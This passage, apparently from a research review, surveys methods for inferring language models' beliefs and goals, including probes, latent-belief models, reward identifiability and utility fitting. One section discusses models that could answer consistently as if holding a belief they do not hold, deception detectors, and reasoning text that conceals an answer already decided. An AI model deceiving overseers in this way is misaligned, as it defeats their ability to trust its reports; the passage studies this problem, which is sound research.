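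Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted quite well when it was active. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words. A researcher with only the second autoencoder might have concluded that the model has no feature for these country names. Older autoencoder designs agreed more across seeds than the newer "TopK" design. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of what the model truly uses.

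Later work makes this less alarming. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features which reappear across seeds carry most of the information that matters for the model's predictions, while each unstable feature has little effect. Groups of unstable features often reflect a small subspace that does reappear. For example, the features from two seeds might be different pairs of axes for the same plane, one rotated relative to the other. An attribution to the subspace could then survive a change of seed even if an attribution to a single feature didn't.

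Features with similar directions can still have different effects, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares how removing each of two matched features changes the output. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### The same design for a truth probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents Surat as being in India, and how far the answer depends on the analysis. Mahale's design needs three things: a set of choices, a claim rule and a threshold. The choices might be these:

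| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Labels | With or without "neither" (2) |
| Training statements | Three mixtures of subjects, all with negations (3) |
| Layer | Four layers from the middle onwards (4) |
| Token | The last word or the full stop (2) |
| Probe family | Logistic regression, support vector machine or difference in means (3) |
| Prompt | The bare statement or a question about it (2) |
| Seed | Five random selections of training statements (5) |

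This makes 1,440 analyses. They would take little compute, because the researcher has to run the model only once for each text and can then fit all the probes to the stored activations. The options exclude training on affirmative sentences alone, because probes trained that way are known to confuse truth with other properties.

The claim rule should use both the statement and its negation. If a probe scores "Surat is in India" as true and "Surat is not in India" as false, the rule gives "represents it as true". The opposite scores give "represents it as false", and any other result gives "no coherent verdict". Probes that reverse on negations, like those at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, would score both sentences as true, so they wouldn't count as support.

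Mahale's smallest circuits show why the researcher also needs to set a minimum standard for the probes in advance, such as an AUROC of 0.9 on unseen statements, including negated ones and ones about subjects outside the training data. The researcher should report how many probes fail under each option, because having more failures under some options than others can change the result as much as any of the choices.

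If a share $\pi$ of the analyses leads to one claim and the rest lead to a single other claim, the flip rate is roughly $2\pi(1-\pi)$. With a modal share of 80%, 32% of pairs of analyses disagree, and with a modal share of 95%, 9.5% do. A threshold of 80% seems too lenient for a probe used to warn people about a model's false statements. The researcher could calibrate the threshold by running all 1,440 analyses on a few hundred statements the model almost certainly has right, and again on a network with random weights, where nearly all the probes should fail the minimum standard.

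Since a new prompt also changes the activations, the researcher should calculate a separate flip rate among analyses that share a prompt. If most of the disagreement disappears, the probes agree about each run of the network, and the network's own state varies with the wording.

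## Degrees of belief inferred from answers to many prompts

When a model gives different answers to two wordings of a question, a researcher can treat the disagreement as evidence against attributing a belief to it. Smolin and Wilder instead treat each answer as a noisy measurement of a single degree of belief. They infer this degree from some of the answers and check whether it predicts the others. If it does, they consider the belief a useful description of the model, in keeping with the behavioural view.

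### Sixteen questions about one patient

Each *case* contains one uncertain fact, and Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model reads a few facts about a person, such as age and weight, and the uncertain fact is whether the person has chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, the model reads a transcript of a party game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the uncertain fact is whether a particular player is a werewolf. The remaining cases describe social science experiments, and the uncertain fact is whether the average outcome will be higher in condition A than in condition B.

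For each case, the model answers 16 separate prompts.

| Kind of question | Number | Example from the medical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | Estimate the probability that the patient has the disease |
| Probability as a category | 2 | Choose from five options, "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should the patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
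| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a sick patient costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy one |

The last three kinds match one another. Someone whose degree of belief is $p$ gains $rp - (1-p)$ points on average from a bet that pays $r$, which is positive if $p > 1/(r+1)$. The researchers set $r$ to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that maximizes its expected points should act the same way in all three framings. Here the prompt supplies the aim, which the analyst had to guess for the counting machine, but the analyst still assumes that the model adopts it.

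### Why the links are restricted

Smolin and Wilder give each case a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they read as the model's degree of belief. A *link function* then connects $z$ to each answer. For yes/no decision $j$, the link is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = \text{yes} \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The values of $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for every case in a domain, and only $z$ varies. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when $z = \operatorname{logit}^{-1}(-\alpha_j/\beta_j)$, its decision threshold. For the stated probability, the link is

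$$a \sim \text{Beta}\big(z\phi,\, (1-z)\phi\big),$$

which has an average of $z$ and gets narrower as $\phi$ grows. A formula similar to the first covers the five-option questions.

Without such restrictions, success would mean little, because one number can encode any behaviour. Let the $j$th decimal digit of $z$ be 1 if the model answers yes to decision $j$ and 0 if it answers no. If each link may depend on its own digit, $z$ reproduces all thirteen decisions, whatever they are. Testing on hidden answers only partly helps, because a flexible enough method could learn patterns that no believer would show, such as accepting a bet that pays 4 points but always refusing the same bet when it pays 9.

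Wilder argues more generally in a blog post that being predictable isn't enough for having beliefs, and that strange enough beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove a similar result about goals. So the analyst needs a standard for how beliefs ought to relate to actions. Smolin and Wilder take theirs from decision theory and require that a higher $z$ never make "yes" less likely.

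This is a strong restriction. If each decision switched sharply from no to yes at its own threshold, the model would have to answer yes to every question whose threshold is below $z$ and no to all the others, which allows only 14 of the $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ possible patterns of answers. The actual links are less strict because they allow for noise.

A small example shows how a prediction works. Suppose $z$ can only be 0.1 or 0.3, and both are equally likely at first. (The real method considers every value from 0 to 1 and learns from the training cases how common each is.) The model states a probability of 0.25. With $\phi = 20$, the Beta density at 0.25 is 0.64 if $z = 0.1$ and 3.78 if $z = 0.3$, so the probability that $z$ is 0.3 becomes

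$$\frac{3.78}{0.64 + 3.78} = 0.855.$$

The observer now predicts whether the model will accept the bet that pays 4 points. Suppose the link has $\alpha = 2.8$ and $\beta = 2$, which puts the threshold at about 20%. The chance of accepting is then 0.17 if $z = 0.1$ and 0.75 if $z = 0.3$. The prediction is

$$0.145 \times 0.17 + 0.855 \times 0.75 = 0.67.$$

### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They fitted the links on one set of cases and made predictions for another. In the main test, they used the three probability questions to predict all thirteen decisions, then used the decisions to predict the probability answers. They measured concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order (0.5 is chance). For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions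 explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers ($R^2$). Less capable models scored much lower, and even those scores may be too high for some of them, because the researchers dropped every case in which any of the 16 answers was unreadable. For Llama 3.1 70B, that removed 37% of the Werewolf cases.

These tests still let the observer see examples of every kind of question during training. A harder test uses one formula for all the decisions with a threshold, bet or cost:

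$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = \text{yes} \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau_j)\big],$$

where $\tau_j$ is the threshold that the prompt implies. The researchers fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on two framings and predicted the third, fitted them on two domains and predicted the third, and then changed both at once. For the most capable models, the area under the ROC curve stayed close to 1 and $R^2$ was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The less capable models did significantly worse than in the first test. This is the best evidence in the study, because an observer who had merely memorised how a model responds to each prompt would have nothing to go on.

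Smolin and Wilder also varied their analysis. They gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one, in case the answers reflected a second quantity, and separately replaced the straight-line links with flexible curves that could still only rise. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions for any of the nine models, so the finding that one number is enough held under both.

The value of that number is less secure. Take any $c$ and any $d > 0$, and define a new scale by $\operatorname{logit}(z') = c + d\operatorname{logit}(z)$. Then

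$$\alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z) = \Big(\alpha_j - \frac{\beta_j c}{d}\Big) + \frac{\beta_j}{d}\operatorname{logit}(z'),$$

so the first formula predicts every decision equally well on either scale. The decisions fix the order of the cases, but only the stated probability ties $z$ to a particular number. The analyst chose that anchor.

The choice matters for weaker models, which often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another framing. In the example, lowering $\alpha$ to 1.7 would move the threshold for the 4-point bet from 20% to 30%. An analyst who anchors $z$ to stated probabilities would say that the model believes a borderline case is 30% likely and is reluctant to bet, while one who anchors it to bets would say that the model believes the case is 20% likely and overstates the probability when asked. Smolin and Wilder note that caution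 about risk could also explain the reluctance. For the strongest models, the differences between framings largely disappear, and the two analysts would nearly agree. For the best models, the stated probability alone also gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

### Beliefs that change during reasoning

High concordance might only show that a model reads the facts of the case sensibly. Any competent reader will rate an elderly patient with diabetes as more likely to have kidney disease than a healthy young one. One model's answers might therefore predict another model's decisions quite well, though nobody would say that the two share a belief state. Smolin and Wilder don't report that comparison between models, but in another experiment they keep the case fixed.

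For each of 30 cases per domain, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning without naming a probability. Each piece was then continued five times by asking the model for a number, which gave $30 \times 5 \times 5 = 750$ answers per model and domain. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation between answers on the same case.

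In a second version, they asked all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better, sometimes much better, than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. The shared reasoning, rather than the facts of the case, can explain this difference, because reasoning that ends by calling Jamie's behaviour suspicious will push every answer after it the same way.

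Predictions were still better than chance when the reasoning differed, so the model's weights and the facts of the case partly determine the answer. The sentence "DeepSeek V3.2 thinks Jamie is probably a werewolf" therefore describes an average over many possible lines of thought. A researcher who asks once gets the belief from one conversation, and a second researcher may get a different belief even if neither made a mistake.

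### Predictable choices and unreliable reasons

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether models can report what their decisions depend on. Models chose between two options, such as two drugs described by efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and named the attribute that mattered most. Each attribute was low, medium or high, and each option was better than the other on at least one.

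They fitted a logistic regression to each model's earlier choices:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f,$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing option A and $d_f$ is the number of levels by which A is better on attribute $f$. The product $\beta_f d_f$ is that attribute's contribution, and the largest contribution in favour of the predicted choice is the inferred *driver*.

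Across four model families, each with and without extended reasoning, the regression predicted 80.4% of new choices. The attribute a model named as driving its choice matched the one inferred by the regression only 61.0% of the time. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have "superficial beliefs", meaning that the models' choices follow stable local priorities that the models can only partly describe.

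Some mismatches occur when the top two contributions are nearly equal. Suppose A is two levels better on efficacy, with $\beta = 0.9$, and one level better on safety, with $\beta = 1.5$. The contributions are 1.8 and 1.5, so the driver is efficacy, but a model that names safety has made only a small error. The stated and inferred drivers disagreed in 42.0% of cases in the quarter of decisions where the top two contributions were closest, and in 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

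On the other hand, 61.0% is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would also score well. If all combinations of levels are equally common, the chosen option is often better on only one or two attributes. A model that named one of those attributes at random would match the driver at least 59% of the time when it made the predicted choice. The models' actual rate in those cases is about $61.0/80.4 = 76\%$, assuming that they rarely name an attribute that counts against their own choice. So the stated reasons provide some information, but not much more than the choice already does.

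Freedman and Toni also tested whether the inferred driver affects the choice. They took 314 decisions in which it differed from the stated one, and deleted one of the two attributes from the prompt. Deleting the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the stated one. So when the two differ, the regression is the better guide to what the model does. This doesn't contradict the finding that the best models' stated probabilities are good measurements, because the models here are mostly smaller and stating a probability is a different task from explaining a choice.

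### Thirty correct answers out of thirty

Repeating a question is an easier way to look for a belief. If a model gives the same answer every time, that seems to indicate a firm belief. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they preceded the question with other answers presented as coming from other AI agents, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

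Xu and colleagues' abstract describes such interference as "mild", but in this experiment all the invented agents confidently gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell much less in their main tests, which mostly put less pressure on the models. A changed answer also doesn't always mean a changed belief. The model may have treated the other agents as better informed, or may have copied the pattern in the conversation, just as a person can go along with a unanimous group without believing what it says. As with the hundred sentences about invented towns, the collapse is evidence about the network's steadiness, not about the robustness of an attribution.

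Xu and colleagues suggest asking about related facts instead of repeating the question. To learn whether a model really knows who held a certain office, one would also ask about that person's nationality and career. If $\hat p^*$ is the share of correct answers to the original question and $\hat p_i$ the share for related question $i$, the *neighbour-consistency* score is

$$S = \hat p^{*} \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i^{\,1/m}.$$

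If a model always answers the main question and seven of eight related questions correctly, but gets the eighth right only 20% of the time, $S$ is $0.2^{1/8} = 0.82$. If it never gets the eighth right, $S$ is zero, even if the only problem is that the question was badly written.

The score predicted how well answers resisted pressure. Among questions that four models had answered with perfect consistency, Xu and colleagues compared the 35% with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest. Misleading peers lowered accuracy by 11–19% in the high group and 23–29% in the low group. However, the high-scoring facts were also better known and easier. Familiarity with a subject would produce both correct related answers and resistance to pressure, so it isn't clear that the connections between facts cause the resistance.

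Smolin and Wilder didn't add misleading text, so a model could pass their tests and still give in to a unanimous group. Its answers might even remain coherent, with all 16 changing to fit a new value of $z$.

### The case for starting with behaviour

Together, these studies show that researchers can learn a good deal about belief without examining a network's internal states. The philosophers Friedman and Duede argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that research on belief should start with behavior. They criticize a common procedure in which a researcher lists the features of belief, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards, finds an internal state that has them and concludes that it is a belief. They think this procedure is too fragile, because other states can have the same features.

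Their main example is *acceptance*, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term. A person accepts a claim if she treats it as true when deciding how to act, whether or not she believes it. An engineer may accept that a bridge will carry its maximum load every day, because being wrong would be disastrous. Acceptances can be accurate, coherent and useful across many subjects, so they could meet all four standards. Unlike beliefs, which change with the evidence, acceptances change with the practical stakes. Training a probe on true and false sentences does not expose it to this difference.

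Friedman and Duede compare the situation to a debate in neuroscience, using flight as an illustration. One has to see birds fly before asking what feathers contribute, because nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. For language models, they propose observing behaviour while varying the training, the prompts, the available tools and the earlier conversation. They ask for severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the property being tested.

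The argument is strongest against probes that researchers have tested in only one setting, and several earlier cases support it. But telling belief apart from acceptance depends on the design of the experiment. A researcher could vary the stakes and read a probe each time, and a behavioural study that never varied the stakes would still confuse belief with acceptance.

Smolin and Wilder vary the stakes through bets and penalties for errors. If a model treated kidney disease as more likely whenever the penalty for missing it rose, its decision thresholds would move away from the instructed ones. The strongest model's thresholds stayed closest to the instructions, which is some evidence for belief over acceptance. The test is also reasonably severe, since weaker models failed parts of it.

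Friedman and Duede concede that a model's stated beliefs may not be its actual ones and that a model can behave in ways that don't match its beliefs. They reply that many practical questions, such as whether long conversations change what a model says and does, can be answered without knowing what it believes. That is fair, but it sets aside the question of what the model believes instead of using behaviour to answer it.

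### Belief or performance

The opposing worry is that an analyst can't tell a belief from a consistent performance by observing behaviour. Suppose a model judges that Jamie is a werewolf with probability 0.7, but answers all 16 questions as if the probability were 0.2. Smolin and Wilder's method would recover $z = 0.2$ and predict every answer well. Their one further check is that a decision should reveal nothing more about the truth once $z$ is known. But if the model lowers its log-odds by the same amount in every case, $z$ still contains all the model's information about the truth, so the performance passes this check too.

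Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why this matters for safety. A capable enough deceiver would be extremely hard to distinguish from an honest model by its behaviour, so many researchers hope that internal methods can do it. Role-play creates a milder version of the problem, since a model that consistently plays a part may or may not have adopted the part's beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues tried to measure this distinction with truth probes. A prompt that appears to make a model lie may also have changed what it believes, in which case its answer is honest.

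Smith and colleagues see similar difficulties with internal methods. To check a deception detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and those labels depend on what the model believes. Smith and colleagues think current models' beliefs may not be determinate enough to settle every label. According to *Did you lie?* (2026), internal evidence could in principle establish beliefs that a model never expresses, but reliable and general evidence of this kind is hard to get.

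There is at least one kind of performance that internal methods do detect. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations partway through, and asked another language model to predict it from the text alone. On easier questions, which mostly require recall, the probes knew the answer long before the text gave it away. For DeepSeek-R1, their measure of this mismatch was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions, where the model seemed to need the reasoning. (Ordinary linear probes performed near chance, and only probes that combined many tokens worked.)

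But Boppana and colleagues also tried a purely behavioural method. They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, which exposed the mismatch just as clearly, with values of 0.505 and 0.010. The reasoning text had concealed the answer the model was going to give. So behaviour in one setting can reveal that behaviour in another is a performance. This method wouldn't work on a model that also concealed its answer when interrupted.

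A stronger test would combine the two kinds of evidence. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a behavioural measure can specify what researchers should look for inside a network. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the activations that seems to encode $z$, shifts the activations along it and asks all 16 questions again. If the direction encodes the belief, a single change $\Delta$ in $\operatorname{logit}(z)$ should account for every new answer, and the log-odds of each decision should move by $\beta_j\Delta$. If the stated probability moves but the bets don't, the direction controls only the model's reports of its belief. To detect the model that hides its judgement of Jamie, the researcher would also have to calibrate the direction on cases in which the model answers honestly, which would require some way of identifying those cases.

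## Goals inferred from behaviour and from internal states

Smolin and Wilder could infer a model's degree of belief from its bets because each prompt gave the model a goal. When the goal is unknown, as it often is, the analyst has to infer both the goal and how the system turns it into actions, but can observe only the behaviour that the two produce together.

### A mouse that may hate cheese

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and always walks to the cheese. The obvious explanation is that it wants the cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that other explanations fit equally well. They split an explanation into a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to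 do in every situation. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. At least three pairs fit the mouse:

| Reward for a step towards the cheese | Reward for a step away | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and follows a fixed rule, "walk towards the cheese" |

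They prove that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always return $\pi$.

The three explanations predict the same steps but differ on what would help the mouse. Somebody who wants to help should bring cheese if the first is right and take it away if the second is. If the third is right, she has no reason to do either. Watching the mouse in more mazes won't show which explanation is right, since a minimiser of $-R$ acts exactly like a maximiser of $R$ in every maze.

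Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short extra program can get $\pi$ from the simplest pair that fits, by applying its planner to its reward, and another can turn $\pi$ into any of the three kinds of pair in the table. Each of these is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Changing the sign of both reward and planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish even a sensible explanation from its opposite.

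The explanation we'd want for a person is probably longer, because it has to include her biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what she'll pay for wine or chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. Length also depends on the programming language, and somebody could design one in which the intended explanation is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann say that inferring a person's goals also requires *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions.

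An analyst of a neural network knows something about how it was trained, as well as its policy. If training rewarded the network for reaching cheese, that favours the ordinary explanation, much as the factory's coins favoured one prior for the counting machine. But a network can also learn a goal that merely coincided with the reward during training.

### Choosing an option 80% of the time

The usual normative assumption is that a system mostly chooses what it prefers and makes more mistakes when the options are close. In the logistic version, the probability of choosing A over B is

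$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward of A minus the reward of B, and $\beta$ is the system's sensitivity to rewards. If the system chooses A 80% of the time, then $\beta\Delta = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. A gap of 1 with a sensitivity of 1.39 fits, and so does a gap of 10 with a sensitivity of 0.139. So does a gap of −1 with a sensitivity of −1.39, which is the mouse that hates cheese again. Collecting more choices between A and B only makes the estimate of 1.39 more precise.

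Choices between other pairs of options add information about the relative sizes of the gaps. If the system also chooses B over C 90% of the time, the product of $\beta$ and the gap between B and C is $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. If $\beta$ is the same for both pairs, the gap between B and C is 1.58 times the gap between A and B, whatever $\beta$ is. Within one system, the scale is therefore only a choice of unit.

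The choice of scale matters when an analyst compares two systems. Suppose a second model chooses A over B 95% of the time, and its log-odds on every pair are 2.12 times as large as the first model's. The second model may care roughly twice as much about the outcomes, or it may care equally and choose more consistently. The choices fit both explanations equally well.

### Levers, buttons and hidden rewards

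Even if the analyst knows the choice rule and its sensitivity, some differences between rewards can't be inferred from behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identify these differences for systems that make a series of choices and may receive a reward after each. They prove that, for systems that choose noisily by a logistic rule, unlimited data on the policy determine the reward up to two kinds of change.

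*Potential shaping* gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole series of moves the additions cancel, apart from the one for the starting point:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Potential shaping changes the total reward of every route from the same start by the same amount, so the best actions stay the same in every environment. We therefore can't tell from the mouse's choices whether it enjoys only eating the cheese or also enjoys each step closer to it, but this ambiguity doesn't affect our predictions of what it will do.

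The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose a lever delivers cheese half the time, and a button always gives a reward of 6.

| Reward if the lever delivers | Reward if it doesn't | Average at 50% | Average at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

When the lever delivers 50% of the time, a mouse with any of these rewards mostly presses the button. If the lever starts to deliver 90% of the time, only the mouse in the first row will mostly switch to it. Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general version: for any action whose possible results have changed in probability, and any average reward one chooses for it, some reward fits the old data and gives the action that average, so a goal inferred in one environment places no limit on behaviour in another.

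That conclusion holds only if the reward can depend on the combination of the action and its result. If the analyst assumes that cheese is worth the same however the mouse gets it, a second lever with different odds is enough to determine both numbers in a row of the table. Data from several environments can therefore reduce this ambiguity, though they can't help with the unknown planner.

We learn less about an agent's preferences if it never makes mistakes. If a mouse always picks A over B and B over C, we learn the order of its preferences but not how strong they are, so we can't predict whether it would take B or a coin toss between A and C. Mistakes reveal the strength of a preference because they become rarer as the preference gets stronger. This works only if the analyst has the right formula for the mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues point out that real people rarely follow any such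 formula exactly.

### Scoring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how well any goal explains a system's behaviour, rather than to identify which goal the system has. The measure, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is based on Dennett's view that we may attribute goals when this helps us predict behaviour.

The analyst first proposes a utility function $U$. For every level of success a system could have at $U$, there is a policy that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as possible. MEG picks whichever of these policies predicts the system best, and compares its predictions with random guessing. For one decision $D$ in situation $S$,

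$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]},$$

where $n$ is the number of available actions.

Let $U$ be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and suppose the mouse walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best $\beta$ is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so $\beta$ times the utility gap of 2 is again 1.39. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for guessing at random, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

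Multiplying $U$ by 10 divides the best $\beta$ by 10, so the score doesn't depend on the scale of $U$. It doesn't depend on the sign of $U$ either, because $\beta$ may be negative, so a mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, but they chose to measure how unlikely it is that a system's performance on $U$ is an accident.

If the analyst doesn't know what $U$ might be, MEG takes the highest score over a set of utility functions. The result then depends on which variables those functions may refer to. A mouse that always walks left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 if the functions may refer only to cheese, because it gets the cheese half the time, as a random walker would. If they may also refer to where the mouse ends up, it scores 0.69, as a mouse that wants to be on the left. Every deterministic policy scores the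 maximum if the functions may refer to its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to score a language model with respect to the text it outputs. McGregor and colleagues' proof that every system ideally pursues some goal also relies on leaving the possible goals unrestricted, and MEG avoids triviality only if the analyst restricts the variables.

MEG can't always separate an end from a means either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects next week only through what happens tomorrow, the system scores at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week.

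They tested the measure in a small simulated grid, where a system has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. As they made a good policy more random, its score fell towards zero, both for the reward they had set and for the best-fitting utility function a small neural network could find. In a second experiment, they kept the policy optimal but enlarged the goal region from one square to several. The score for the reward they had set fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing the goal. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, which also fit the narrower goal of reaching only those squares. An analyst who trusted the highest score would have attributed a narrower goal than the one the policy was optimal for.

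### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, infer preferences from the choices of language models. They describe two outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and ask which the model would prefer. With 500 outcomes, they fit a utility to each by assuming that

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}.$$

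Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of an outcome's utility, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has the same role as the logistic curve.

Larger models' choices fitted this formula better. Cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, fell below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Larger models were also more decisive, but by the earlier argument about scale, this could reflect either stronger preferences or more consistent choices.

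The tests used seven languages and varied the punctuation and spelling, the phrasing of the question, the labels of the options, and whether a long software task came first. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities under different versions correlated strongly, so these two models' rankings of outcomes are fairly robust to such changes.

Their most striking results are less secure. To compare lives in different countries, they fit a curve $a\ln N + b$ to the utility of saving $N$ people, and find that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the slope $a$ is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is

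$$\frac{N_{\text{US}}}{N_{\text{Japan}}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}}}{a}\right).$$

If $a$ is 0.5, for example, a rate of ten requires a difference in $b$ of 1.15. If a new wording changed this difference by half a unit in either direction, the rate would be about 4 or 27. Utilities in the study run from roughly −3 to 3, so half a unit is a modest shift, and the correlation across all outcomes could stay high. The claim that GPT-4o ranks one country's lives above another's can therefore be robust to a change in wording even if the exchange rate is not.

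### Always answering "A"

The order of the options matters more than the wording. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues think this pattern of always answering "A" expresses indifference. They average over both orders, which turns such cases into 50–50 choices. The fitted utilities then predict held-out choices much better.

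A habit of favouring the first option would explain the same answers without indifference. Suppose a model slightly prefers the car, with log-odds of 1, and the habit adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. The model then picks the car 98% of the time when the car comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, but without the habit the model would pick the car 73% of the time. On this reading, averaging over the two orders correctly shows which option the model prefers but makes weak preferences look weaker than they are. The better fit after averaging is compatible with both readings.

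Some later studies also report robust preferences. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates how much models would pay for features of a choice, and found similar coefficients after swapping the options. Order bias remained, and in smaller models it was too strong for the formula to be fitted. *EconEvals* (2025) infers an interest rate from how six models trade money now against money later. Across 36 prompts, the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance and the prompt almost none. But the prompts differed only in the names of people, so they are nearly copies of one analysis. Other studies use surveys to infer a model's cultural values, and Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that this work often lacks systematic checks of robustness.

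### One ordering or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question the assumption that a model has one set of utilities. They asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of jokes, people to sacrifice in a traffic accident, city populations and isotope half-lives. They presented each pair in four wordings and both orders.

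If a single ranking of the items, plus the same kind of noise for each item, explained the choices, a model that picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more than such noise allows. They still broke it when Chawla and colleagues compared only answers to prompts with the same wording and order, so prompt changes can't be the whole cause.

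This result doesn't refute the formula in "Utility Engineering", although Chawla and colleagues present it as a test of that kind of model. Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own variance. If A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3, the formula predicts that the model will pick A over B 92% of the time, B over C 63%, and A over C only 74%. These choices break the rule even though the average utilities put the outcomes in a single order. No choice of variances can produce a true cycle, but Chawla and colleagues give an example of one from GPT-OSS 20B, which sacrifices a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. It is unclear how much of the average violation comes from cycles.

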